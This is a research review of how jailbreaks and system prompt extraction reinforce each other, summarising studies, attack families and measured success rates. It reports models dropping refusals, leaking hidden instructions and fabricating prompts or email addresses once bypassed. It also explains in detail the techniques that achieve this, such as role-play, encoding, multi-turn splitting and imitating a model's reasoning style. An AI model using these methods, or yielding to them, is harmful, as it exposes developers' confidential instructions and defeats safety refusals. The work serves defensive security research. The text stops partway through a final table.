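# Jailbreaks combined with system prompt extraction: how each helps the other, and how defenders test for both

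## System prompts, refusals and the two kinds of attack

Jailbreaking and system prompt extraction are two ways of attacking applications built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A jailbreak gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse to do. Extraction gets it to reveal its system prompt, the instructions that an application's developer places before the user's messages and usually hides from the user. An attacker can combine the two by adding a jailbreak to an extraction request that the model would otherwise refuse.

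What an attacker gains from extracting a system prompt depends on what the developer wrote in it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) lists business logic, safety-related instructions and private information such as passwords among the things a system prompt may contain.

### What the model reads

An application usually sends the model more than the user's message. In a shop's customer assistant, for example, the software assembles one long text before each reply. The text starts with the system prompt, which might tell the model to serve this shop's customers, use certain tools and keep the discount rules private. The conversation so far and the customer's newest message follow, perhaps with a product page that the software has retrieved and the result of a stock lookup. Special marker tokens divide the parts and label each with a role, such as system,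 user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) or tool. The model generates its reply from the whole text.

The discount rules have to be in the text the model reads, because the model needs them to quote the right price. Their secrecy therefore depends entirely on what the model writes. With file permissions, by contrast, the operating system checks whether a program has the right to open a file and withholds the contents if it doesn't.

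*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes role labels as "conventions, not architectural separation". *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that models settle conflicts between instructions by learned heuristics rather than hard constraints. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the software runs them. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data through separate channels, but nobody has found an equally clean fix for language models.

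The labels have some effect because developers train models to respect them. Models learn an instruction hierarchy, in which developer instructions should outrank those from users and retrieved text. Wallace and colleagues taught it to GPT-3.5 Turbo with synthetic examples in which lower-ranked instructions either agreed or conflicted with higher-ranked ones. For example, the shop assistant should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but should refuse to ignore its instructions and sell everything for a dollar. Later work has extended the idea, but *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published training recipe had gone beyond three or four levels as of June 2026.

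With training of this kind, security also depends on labelling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) observes that when an application gives text a privileged label, that text has more influence on the model, whoever wrote it.

Even when text is correctly labelled, its style can override the label in determining which role a model assigns to it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning passages scored 85% on the "reasoning" role with correct labels and 83% with every label removed. When the entire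 conversation was wrapped in the user label, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. This test used a single conversation, but the effect seems to matter for security. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

### Two sources of refusal

Suppose the shop assistant refuses to help one customer make a bomb and refuses to tell another how large an order has to be before the discount starts. The bomb refusal comes from safety training, and the same model would give it in any application, with or without a system prompt. The discount refusal comes from one line in the shopkeeper's system prompt, and without that line the model would probably answer.

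OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes this difference in the company's public description of how its models should behave. Neither developers nor users can override the hard safety rules. Developers' instructions apply within those limits, and users' instructions apply within whatever the developer allows. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept an updated version of this chain of command when it revised the Model Spec in October 2026. The Model Spec is a target, and OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its production models did not yet fully match it.

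The two refusals can look identical from the outside. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, treats run-time instructions and later training as separate influences on refusal. It also sorts refusals by the reason the model gives, including a category for those that give no clear reason. A tester who gets a bare "I can't help with that" from the shop assistant does not know whether training or the shopkeeper's line produced it, and so cannot tell which of the two a successful bypass got past.

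The sources of refusals also overlap. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to decline explicit requests for the system prompt but still answer ordinary questions, such as whether it has a browser tool. A model with that training may keep the discount rules secret even if the shopkeeper never asked it to. A developer can also write safety rules into the system prompt to back up the model's training. So the subject of a refusal, such as bombs or discounts, is not enough to tell whether it came from training or the system prompt.

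There is some evidence that the two kinds of refusal rely on the same mechanism. The hierarchy training improved defence against extraction by 63%, and it improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 30% even though Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The trained model also became more likely to refuse both innocent questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. It is unclear how much to infer from these results. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. The evaluation also placed the jailbreak text in the system message, which has the highest rank, so learning to rank developers above users cannot by itself explain the gain.

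### Jailbreak, injection, extraction, disclosure

In the broad sense, a jailbreak, or refusal bypass, is any input that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, whatever the source of the refusal. Many researchers use the word more narrowly. Wallace and colleagues reserve it for escapes from trained safety behaviour, and Serpa and colleagues for attempts to elicit harmful output. These narrower definitions don't cover getting past the shopkeeper's secrecy line, which causes the refusal that matters most for extraction.

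Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The result can be harmless. In an example from Serpa and colleagues, a model meant to summarise a book writes a cheesecake recipe instead. An attacker can type the injection into the chat (direct injection) or plant it in a web page, email or document that the model will later read (indirect injection).

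An extraction query is a request meant to make a model reveal its system prompt or other hidden configuration, whether or not it succeeds. Disclosure occurs when the model reveals hidden instructions, word for word or in substance, in one reply or piece by piece over many. A combined attack uses a refusal bypass and an extraction query together or in sequence.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed by a study's stated criterion, so two studies with different criteria can report very different rates for the same model. An adaptive attacker changes later attempts in response to earlier replies, as a person naturally would. A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks a model's inputs or outputs. Its false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, such as a customer's question about whether a discount applies.

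### From prompt leaking to measured extraction

In September 2022 the programmer Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, following a user's instructions instead of its developer's. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection", compared it to SQL injection and showed that it could also leak the original prompt. Willison hoped for separate channels for instructions and data, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. In November 2022 Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, distinguished "prompt leaking" from "goal hijacking", in which the attacker makes the model print a chosen text. In July 2023 Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured extraction systematically, using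 prompts they already knew so that they could check whether an extracted text was real. In a later, extended version of the study, they tested eleven models and recovered most prompts almost completely from each. They recovered 86% of the prompts from GPT-4, which marks the boundary between system prompt and user message.

### Why one success does not imply another

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that jailbreak or injection techniques can help extraction, but that success on one objective does not establish success on the other. Perez and Ribeiro's early GPT-3 results fit this. They ran two attacks against the same 35 application prompts: goal hijacking, which gets the model to drop its task, and prompt leaking, which gets it to recite its instructions. The best version of goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the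 time, and the best version of prompt leaking succeeded 23.6% of the time.

A bypass can also work without revealing the real system prompt. Language models are good at inventing plausible system prompts, so a model may stop refusing but give a fabricated one. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had to build a separate estimator to tell real extractions from invented ones by checking whether different queries to the same application gave consistent answers.

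A model can also disclose its system prompt without a bypass. If the shopkeeper never asked for secrecy and the model wasn't trained to protect its prompt, a customer who asks for the instructions may receive them because there is no refusal to get past. The 2023 measurements used test prompts from public collections of ordinary task instructions and role descriptions, most of which presumably contained no request for secrecy. High extraction rates on such prompts show that models repeat what they have read, but provide little evidence of how well a model keeps its prompt secret when told to.

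Disclosure also does not show that safety training has failed. An assistant that recites the discount rules may still refuse the bomb request every time. Serpa and colleagues extracted a planted secret from 296 of 363 models, but they state that extracting the secret does not show that a model is vulnerable to harmful-content jailbreaks.

The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a match. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito counted an exact match when every sentence of the true prompt appeared in the attacker's guess, and an approximate match when the guess preserved at least 90% of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in order. GPT-4's 86% is the approximate-match rate, and its exact-match rate is 63.3%. For one version of Vicuna, an open model, the rates were 94.2% approximate and 42.5% exact. An approximate match would be enough for an attacker who wants the discount threshold.

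### The two claims

Two claims connect jailbreaks with extraction:

1. A refusal bypass makes disclosure more likely.
2. Disclosure makes later bypasses more likely.

Both claims are plausible, and researchers often state them in passing. Wallace and colleagues write that knowing the prompt can aid other attacks. Nayan and colleagues write that leaked prompts can weaken safety controls and enable targeted follow-on attacks. These papers are about defences, and the remarks are background motivation rather than tested findings.

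To test whether bypasses help disclosure, a researcher would send the same extraction query to the same model under the same system prompt, with and without the bypass, and compare how often the true text comes out. To test the reverse, the researcher would give one group of attackers the system prompt, withhold it from another, and allow both the same number of attempts. Finding that models which leak their prompts are also easy to jailbreak is not enough, because weak training could cause both without either attack helping the other.

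The answers may also depend on where the refusal comes from. A leaked system prompt would show an attacker the exact wording of the shopkeeper's secrecy rule and its exceptions, which looks useful for getting around it. The leak would reveal much less about why the model refuses to help with bombs, because that refusal comes from training and the prompt may not mention it.

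## Published jailbreak families and the weakness each relies on

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and much of the literature on why jailbreaks work starts from them. The paper used them to explain why refusals that come from safety training, like the shop assistant's refusal to help with a bomb, can fail, but they also apply to a secrecy rule in a system prompt.

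### Two ways for refusal training to fail

Some jailbreaks exploit what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. A chat model is trained to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to refuse certain requests. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by going against what it learned from the first two.

One family of attacks adds harmless-looking demands about how the answer should begin. The model tends to follow them because its training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. Once it has written a cooperative opening, it is very unlikely to refuse, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the text it learned from. A second family forbids the phrases that refusals normally contain.

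Wei and colleagues checked this explanation with controls. They gave 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety tests to GPT-4. It answered 22% of them when they made it begin with a cooperative opening, and 6% when they made it begin with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when they forbade refusal phrases, and none when they reversed the rules to encourage such phrases. The sample is small (22% is seven requests), but the results suggest that the content of the constraint matters, not just the presence of odd instructions.

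Mismatched generalisation occurs because models learn to read and write from an enormous range of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of requests. Models can therefore understand some inputs that they haven't learned to refuse. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests in an attack that used this encoding, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them. The more capable model was less safe here, and Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up could make the problem worse. They also argue that a safety mechanism needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a filter can't recognise a harmful message it can't decode.

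For the shop assistant's discount rules, competing objectives would mean that the model's tendency to help the customer conflicts with the shopkeeper's instruction to keep the rules secret. Mismatched generalisation would mean that the model has learned to refuse familiar extraction queries but doesn't recognise the same query in an unusual form. This differs somewhat from the bomb case, because developers can train a model on many examples of requests for weapons, but nobody trained it on this shop's discounts. The secrecy refusal depends on a general ability to apply whatever rule a developer writes, which seems more fragile, though Wei and colleagues didn't test it.

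The two failure modes are still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could only test commercial models from the outside, so they call their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the idea a "prominent hypothesis" and said the specific reasons for failure were not sufficiently understood.

### The families and what each could add to extraction

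Researchers have mostly classified jailbreaks and prompt leakage attacks separately. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys both, but it sorts leakage attacks largely by how researchers obtained the attack text, and jailbreaks by the attacker's access to the model and how the attack is built. This makes it hard to see which jailbreak weakness a given extraction attack uses.

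*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated agent that extracts system prompts using 28 techniques, 14 for single messages and 14 for longer conversations. The paper sorts these techniques under the two failure modes. The table below sorts seven published jailbreak families the same way. The effects in its disclosure column are inferred from each family's weakness, not measured.

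| Family | Failure mode | Weakness | Possible contribution to disclosure | Defence it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Competing objectives (Wei and colleagues) or mismatched generalisation (Zheng and colleagues) | Playing a part well can conflict with a restriction | The model may treat secrecy as a rule for a character it has stopped playing | Whether a refusal survives a change of persona |
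| Instruction override | Competing objectives | The model doesn't reliably rank instructions by their source | The secrecy line may lose its force | The instruction hierarchy |
| Constraints on how the answer begins | Competing objectives | A cooperative opening makes a later refusal unlikely | A reply that starts as a recitation may continue as one | Whether the model can stop partway; output guardrails |
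| Obfuscation | Mismatched generalisation | Refusal training rarely covers encoded or disguised text | It may hide the query from an input check, or the leaked text from an output check | Filters that match known wording |
| Translation | Mismatched generalisation | Refusal training is uneven across languages | The substance may come out with no words in common with the original | Multilingual refusal training; output checks that compare meaning |
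| Splitting across turns | Either | Each message looks harmless alone | Small disclosures may add up to the whole prompt | Monitoring of whole conversations |
| Persuasion | Competing objectives | A plausible reason makes refusing look unhelpful | The model may accept that this user has a right to see the instructions | Whether a refusal depends on claims the model can't check |

The two categories are loose enough that researchers disagree about where role-play belongs, and both sides could be right about the same attack. Wei and colleagues put popular persona attacks under competing objectives because these contain dense instructions and often dictate how the reply starts. Zheng and colleagues treat role-play as an unusual framing that refusal training never covered.

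Splitting a request across turns is also hard to assign to one mode. *Jailbroken* left multi-turn attacks as an open question, and Zheng and colleagues list such techniques under both modes. These attacks deserve defenders' attention because Zheng and colleagues report that their multi-turn techniques gained 40% over single messages on defended models. The weakness to translation is well enough established that researchers use it as a standard test. *TERM* (2026), a paper about a defence, includes multilingual requests among its seven attack families.

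There are finer ways to divide the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify prompt injections by which part of the injected text does the work:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily an inspector can read it
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation or role it sets up
- the form it demands of the response

Most families in the table correspond to one of these. The apparent source has no row of its own, although it matters a lot for extraction.

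Damianakis and Psounis also summarise AI companies' documents as a hierarchy of authority, much like the Model Spec's chain of command. Jailbreaks in the narrow sense attack the top level, the hard safety rules, while extracting a confidential system prompt breaks only the application's rules. An attack family that fails completely against the bomb refusal might therefore still work against the discount refusal.

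Real attacks usually combine techniques from more than one row of the table. Damianakis and Psounis found this when they labelled thousands of attack instructions from a collection of more than 440,000, drawn from twenty public datasets. In *Jailbroken*, the strongest combination of simple techniques got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the harmful requests, far more than any of them did alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that this is due to mismatched generalisation, because a combination takes the input further from anything in the safety training than each technique would alone. Testing a model against each family separately therefore doesn't show how it will handle two at once.

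In 2025 the security vendor HiddenLayer, which has a commercial interest in such findings, reported that one template made nearly all major models produce harmful output and leak their system prompts.

### Role confusion

Both failure modes concern the content and form of a request, whereas role confusion concerns who seems to be making it. The gardening experiment by Ye and colleagues showed that a model can recognise its own reasoning by style even under the wrong label. They argue that models generally infer who is speaking from how the text sounds. Text that sounds like a trusted speaker then gets that speaker's authority.

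One experiment added invented reasoning to harmful requests to test its effect on trained refusals. An automated system wrote the reasoning in the style of the target model's own, and the text went into an ordinary user message. The experiment covered six OpenAI models and 313 harmful requests. Without the invented reasoning, the models complied with 0–4% of requests, and OpenAI's published figures for standard jailbreaks were equally low. Adding it raised the attack success rate to over 80% for o4-mini and the two open-weight gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% across the GPT-5 family.

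Two further tests suggest that the attack succeeded because of its style. Ye and colleagues replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, and the success rate barely changed (60%, against 63% for plausible ones), so the quality of the argument seems to have mattered little. When they instead kept the argument and removed the stylistic marks of the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewriting a text can change more than its style, but a drop this large is hard to explain if the models were responding to the text's meaning.

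A trained refusal is vulnerable because a reasoning model decides whether to comply as it reasons. If it mistakes someone else's text for its own conclusion that the request is fine, it has nothing left to decide. The refusal to reveal the system prompt depends instead on the model telling the operator from the user, and a user whose message sounds like the operator's instructions could be given the operator's authority.

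Ye and colleagues didn't test system prompt extraction, so this second half of the argument is an inference, though some of their other results support it. In 200 real conversations run through each of four models, text written in a user's style still registered as 76–88% user text after they relabelled it as tool output. They also found that the further a passage stood from the start of the input, the less it registered as system text, and that inserting system labels had no effect. They suggest this explains why long system prompts lose priority. If it holds generally, a secrecy rule near the end of a long system prompt may carry less weight than the developer expects. The measurements cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the largest commercial models behave the same way.

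A model can resist a planted instruction because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, or because its training included similar attacks. In the same paper, Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on the second. Defences that depend on training examples should stop old attacks much better than new ones.

### How the families age

In 2023, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of requests. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the format. But at least one of the other attacks succeeded for every harmful request in the set.

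Recent frontier models show the same pattern more strongly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed templates, such as encodings, split text and well-known personas, succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Methods in which an attacking model searched for a working prompt and adapted to the replies had a best rate of 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

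The success of persuasion has varied more across model versions. A single attempt at a persuasive rewrite succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco changed the attacking model between rounds, which could account for part of the last increase. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a new version is as resistant as the old one.

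Franco also noticed that about a fifth of the confirmed successes opened like refusals, or with defensive or educational framing, and then supplied the harmful content. An assistant might likewise decline to share its instructions and then describe them in the next sentence, and a tester who read only the opening would record a refusal.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven smaller open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Instruction override produced at least partly harmful answers 8.0% of the time, compared with 7.7% for plain harmful requests, 14.0% for role-play and 62.3% for obfuscation. Only 7.1% of the responses to obfuscated requests counted as fully harmful, and Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated their automated judge against human labels. Results also varied widely between models. Role-play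 worked on 62% of prompts for Mistral-7B but only 2% for Llama-3-8B, so a family that rarely works on one model can still be effective against another of similar size.

Obfuscation can still work on frontier models, despite Franco's figures. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) includes 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Of these, 19 used ciphers, and some of those combined several techniques. Well-known encodings seem to have become less effective when used alone.

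#### Custom GPTs

All these figures concern harmful requests. The closest equivalent for system prompt disclosure is a December 2025 study of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and tools. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) started with the top-ranked GPTs in each category of OpenAI's store and asked them for their instructions. This worked on 80.2% of them without a jailbreak.

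They then tried twelve known attack methods on the GPTs that had resisted. Two older persona methods and telling the model to disregard its context all scored 0%. A more elaborate form of role-play, which rewrites the request and nests it inside a scenario, reached 21.1%. Hexadecimal encoding reached 63.2%, and long inputs packed with examples reached 84.2%. The percentages imply that this group had only 19 GPTs, so 21.1% is four of them and the ranking of the methods in the middle means little. The gap between zero and 16 out of 19 is much less likely to be due to chance.

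Wu and colleagues think OpenAI had probably trained its models on the older attacks. They had no way to check this, but it fits the idea that models learn to recognise particular attacks. The encoding result is also far above Franco's near-zero rates for fixed templates. The two studies differ in several ways, including the developer of the models, the exact methods and the judging. One possible reason for the gap is that a secrecy rule is easier to get past than a trained safety refusal, as one would expect from the ladder of authority. Testing that would require running the same attack against both kinds of refusal in the same model. The Raccoon benchmark compares extraction techniques in controlled settings, but it covers only the disclosure side.

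Wu and colleagues also tried to get GPTs to misuse their tools, for example by running code that reveals system files. On average, these attacks worked best when the instructions came from outside the user's message. Success rates averaged 92.2% for instructions in an application that ChatGPT could read and 95.4% for instructions in uploaded files, compared with 40.5% for the same requests typed into the chat. The researchers tried the encoded and role-play versions only on GPTs that had already resisted the typed request, so the lower scores for those versions aren't comparable. All of these rates measure tool misuse, not disclosure of the system prompt, and count a success if any one of three tries worked.

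Wu and colleagues suggest that the GPTs' defences are weaker against instructions that don't come directly from the user. Their disclosure results can't confirm this. Their requests for details of a GPT's tools and files succeeded every time, whether they typed them or planted them in another application, so the planted requests could not have had a higher success rate.

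## Do refusal bypasses make disclosure more likely?

A refusal bypass seems to make disclosure more likely when a model would otherwise refuse but its refusal is only moderately strong. If the model has no reason to refuse, a plain request often works about as well. At the other extreme, the newest frontier models resisted every method that one large audit tried in 2026.

The evidence that refusal bypasses make disclosure more likely is indirect, because a direct test would compare the same extraction query with and without a bypass, and researchers have mostly run only partial versions of that test. In Wu, Wu and Zheng's study of custom GPTs, for example, the best jailbreak method worked on most of the GPTs that had resisted a plain request, but few had resisted, and all were versions of one company's product.

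### One technique against two

In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test of combining techniques. They collected links to more than 48,000 custom GPTs, sampled 200 at random and obtained the instructions of 197. They gave these instructions to seven models as system prompts and attacked the models.

The attacks fell into 14 categories of three attacks each, covering most of the familiar jailbreak families, including role-play, instruction override, obfuscation, translation and constraints on how the answer begins. Wang and colleagues also paired five of the categories in every possible way, which gave ten combinations, each a single message that uses two techniques. They ran all the attacks without a defence, and again with each of 14 secrecy instructions they had gathered from social media, code repositories and the GPTs themselves.

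Each single attack in Raccoon combines an extraction query with one technique. Raccoon therefore compares one technique with two, without a plain request as a baseline.

An attack succeeded if the reply scored above 0.8 on ROUGE-L recall, a standard measure of overlap between two texts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the true prompt}}$$

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the shop assistant's system prompt has 200 words, an attack succeeds when more than 160 of them appear in the reply in their original order. An attack can therefore succeed even if the reply adds text or changes a few words. But a reply that revealed only the discount threshold would count as a failed attack, and so would a complete French translation of the prompt.

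The table gives the attack success rates that Wang and colleagues report. "Best" is the rate for the most successful attack. "Average" is the mean rate for the most successful attacks from each category or combination. The defended figures are averages over the 14 secrecy instructions. The four digits after a GPT model's name are its release date.

| Model | No defence: best single | No defence: best combination | Defended: best single | Defended: best combination | Defended: average single | Defended: average combination |
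|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 95% | 92% | 90% | 90% | 57% | 38% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 90% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini-Pro | 95% | 87% | 60% | 80% | 23% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 91% | 91% | 61% | 77% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | 84% | 88% | 26% | 53% | 9% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | 94% | 92% | 57% | 71% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 99% | 96% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Without a defence, a second technique added almost nothing to the worst case. This is expected, because there was little to make most of these models refuse and one technique already worked on nearly every prompt.

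With a defence, the results depended on how well the model followed the secrecy instruction. The two open models, Llama-2 and Mixtral, barely followed it, so a single technique still worked about 90% of the time and combinations had little room to improve on that. GPT-4-1106 followed it very well, and combinations raised the worst case only from 3% to 5%. The larger gains were in the four models in between, where the worst case rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. For GPT-3.5-1106, it rose from 26% to 53%.

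These gains probably don't come from picking the best of many results, because the 42 single attacks had more chances to score high by luck than the ten combinations did. However, three of the five categories used in the combinations were the ones that had worked best on GPT-4-1106, so the pairs were not arbitrary.

The averages are much less impressive. With defences in place, they rose clearly only for Gemini-Pro and fell a lot for the two open models. Wang and colleagues suggest that combinations evade defences better but are harder for a model to follow. Some of their other results fit this explanation. Splitting a request into parts, which demands a lot of the model, worked only on GPT-4-1106, the most capable model tested. Models that scored higher on a general test of instruction-following were also more vulnerable when undefended.

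Wang and colleagues also counted how often a combination beat both of the techniques in it. This happened in 7 of 70 cases (ten combinations on seven models) without a defence and in 25 of 70 with one. However, the second count uses only the secrecy instruction that most favoured combinations on each model, so a typical defence would give a lower count. Beating both techniques is also a weaker result than a true interaction, since an attacker could try the two techniques one after the other.

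Raccoon supports the claim that combining bypass techniques helps against a moderately strong refusal, at least for an attacker who can find the best combination. An attacker who picked a combination at random would often do no better than with a single technique.

All seven models are now very old. Zheng and colleagues have since run Raccoon's attacks on four somewhat newer models, using a system prompt they already knew and three attempts per model. They measured the semantic similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt, where 1 is a perfect match in meaning. Raccoon's attacks scored 0.95 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.94 on Gemini Flash, but only 0.76 on Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.70 on GPT-4o, so old attacks can still recover a lot from some newer models. The test didn't separate single attacks from combinations, so it doesn't show whether combining them still helps.

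### Getting an answer and getting the right one

A bypass can get a model to answer, but the answer may be wrong. The clearest example comes from an early study that targeted training data instead of system prompts. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for people's email addresses, which it could know only from its training data. Many of the addresses came from the public internal emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company, which have been widely copied online.

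They compared three kinds of request: a plain question, the question preceded by a known role-play jailbreak, and the question with the jailbreak spread over a short conversation that also encouraged the model to guess if it wasn't sure.

| Request | Common addresses: model gave one (of 88) | Common addresses: correct | Rare addresses: model gave one (of 100) | Rare addresses: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
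| Plain question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jailbreak, then question | 46 | 26 | 50 | 0 |
| Jailbreak spread over several turns | 85 | 37 | 97 | 0 |

This is close to the ideal test, because the question stayed the same while the bypass changed. For common addresses, the jailbreak made a large difference that repetition doesn't explain. When Li and colleagues collected five replies per address, the plain question produced at least one correct answer for 8% of addresses, compared with 61% for the jailbreak and 80% for its longer version.

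For the rare addresses, the longer jailbreak got ChatGPT to give an address in 97 of 100 cases, but every one was wrong. The model also gave 101 phone numbers for 300 Enron contacts, none of them correct. Bypassing the refusal got the model to answer, but it then made up the information it lacked. Counting refusals alone would therefore have made the address attack look almost completely successful.

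Some of the 37 correct answers could be good guesses rather than disclosures, because most Enron addresses follow a simple pattern of first name and last name, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. On 50 email addresses of university staff, which are less predictable as a group, each jailbreak produced only two correct answers.

The system prompt is in the text the model is reading, so the model can always copy it. Training data has to be recalled from memory, and the model may not know a rare email address. A successful bypass should therefore help more with extracting system prompts than it did with extracting addresses in the email study, though the model could still invent a prompt.

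Li and colleagues' results for New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, are a rough guide to what happens when the answer is in the model's input. New Bing could search the web and read the results. In response to plain requests without a jailbreak, it gave the correct email address for 47 of the 50 university staff. The guide is only rough because New Bing was also less likely to refuse, so having the answer in its input was not the only change.

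*RECAP* (2025), a more recent study of training data, suggests that filters the provider runs outside the model are another obstacle. Its system gets models to reproduce passages from copyrighted books, and its jailbreaking step got past more than 75% of the refusals on every model. Yet the overlap with the real text was much lower for Gemini (0.212 on ROUGE-L) than for Claude 3.7 (0.468) or GPT-4.1 (0.624), a gap that *RECAP* attributes to these filters. A similar filter for system prompt text could stop the user from seeing the prompt even if a bypass removed the refusal completely.

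### Jailbreak methods with a new goal

Some jailbreaks come from optimisation, in which a program repeatedly changes the input and keeps the changes that make a desired reply more likely. It seems natural to reuse such a program for extraction, with the system prompt as the desired reply instead of a harmful answer.

In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) adapted two well-known jailbreak optimisers, GCG and AutoDAN, to extract system prompts. They attacked 50 real applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots, choosing ones whose system prompts were public so that they could check the results. GCG recovered 8% of the prompts exactly and AutoDAN 18%, while the better of two collections of handwritten queries recovered 20%. Their own method, PLeak, which they designed for extraction, recovered 68%.

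They attribute the difference to how strict the goal is. A jailbreak succeeds if the reply is harmful in any wording, whereas extraction has to reproduce a specific text word for word. PLeak therefore starts with the first few words of a prompt and gradually lengthens the target. It also sends several queries and keeps the text the replies have in common. With only one query, its exact recovery rate fell from 68% to 42%.

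The comparison on Poe exaggerates PLeak's advantage, though. PLeak also asked for the prompt in a slightly altered form, which can get past a filter that looks for the original text. Hui and colleagues didn't know whether Poe's applications had such filters, but they report that the alteration raised PLeak's success rate by about 50 percentage points on a looser measure that counts any reply containing the whole prompt. On that measure, PLeak scored 72% and the modified AutoDAN 26%, so the alteration could account for the whole 46-point gap.

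The laboratory tests are a better comparison. Hui and colleagues tested five collections of prompts on each of five small open models. On the looser measure, the modified GCG recovered more than half of the prompts in only four of the 25 pairings and the modified AutoDAN in three, while PLeak recovered at least 67% in every pairing. Most of the pairings where GCG or AutoDAN passed half involved one collection of role descriptions, from which GCG recovered 97% on one model and 99% on another. Those prompts follow a similar pattern, so an optimiser that learned to extract some of them could extract the rest. On a third model, however, GCG recovered only 6% of the same prompts.

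This is good evidence that a jailbreak optimiser is a poor tool for extracting prompts unless someone redesigns it for that. It's weaker evidence about whether getting past a refusal helps. The laboratory models were small and old, and the developers of the Poe applications had chosen to make their prompts public, so they had little reason to tell the model to keep them secret. Most of these tests probably involved no strong refusal, and the difficulty was in getting an accurate copy of the prompt.

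### Plain requests

Zheng and colleagues began their work on JustAsk, the automated extraction agent, by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt. Claude Code disclosed all 6,973 tokens without a refusal bypass.

Claude Code also passes some of its work to subagents, which have their own system prompts. The subagents refused the same request at first, but disclosed their prompts after Zheng and colleagues told Claude Code to use a strategy designed for extraction. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the general pattern that a plain request is enough unless the model refuses, in which case persuasion helps.

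They also compared a plain request with their full method on Claude Sonnet 4, using a system prompt they knew. The full method chooses among 28 techniques and adapts to what has worked so far. Each score is the semantic similarity for the best attempt.

| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Techniques chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
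| Full method | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

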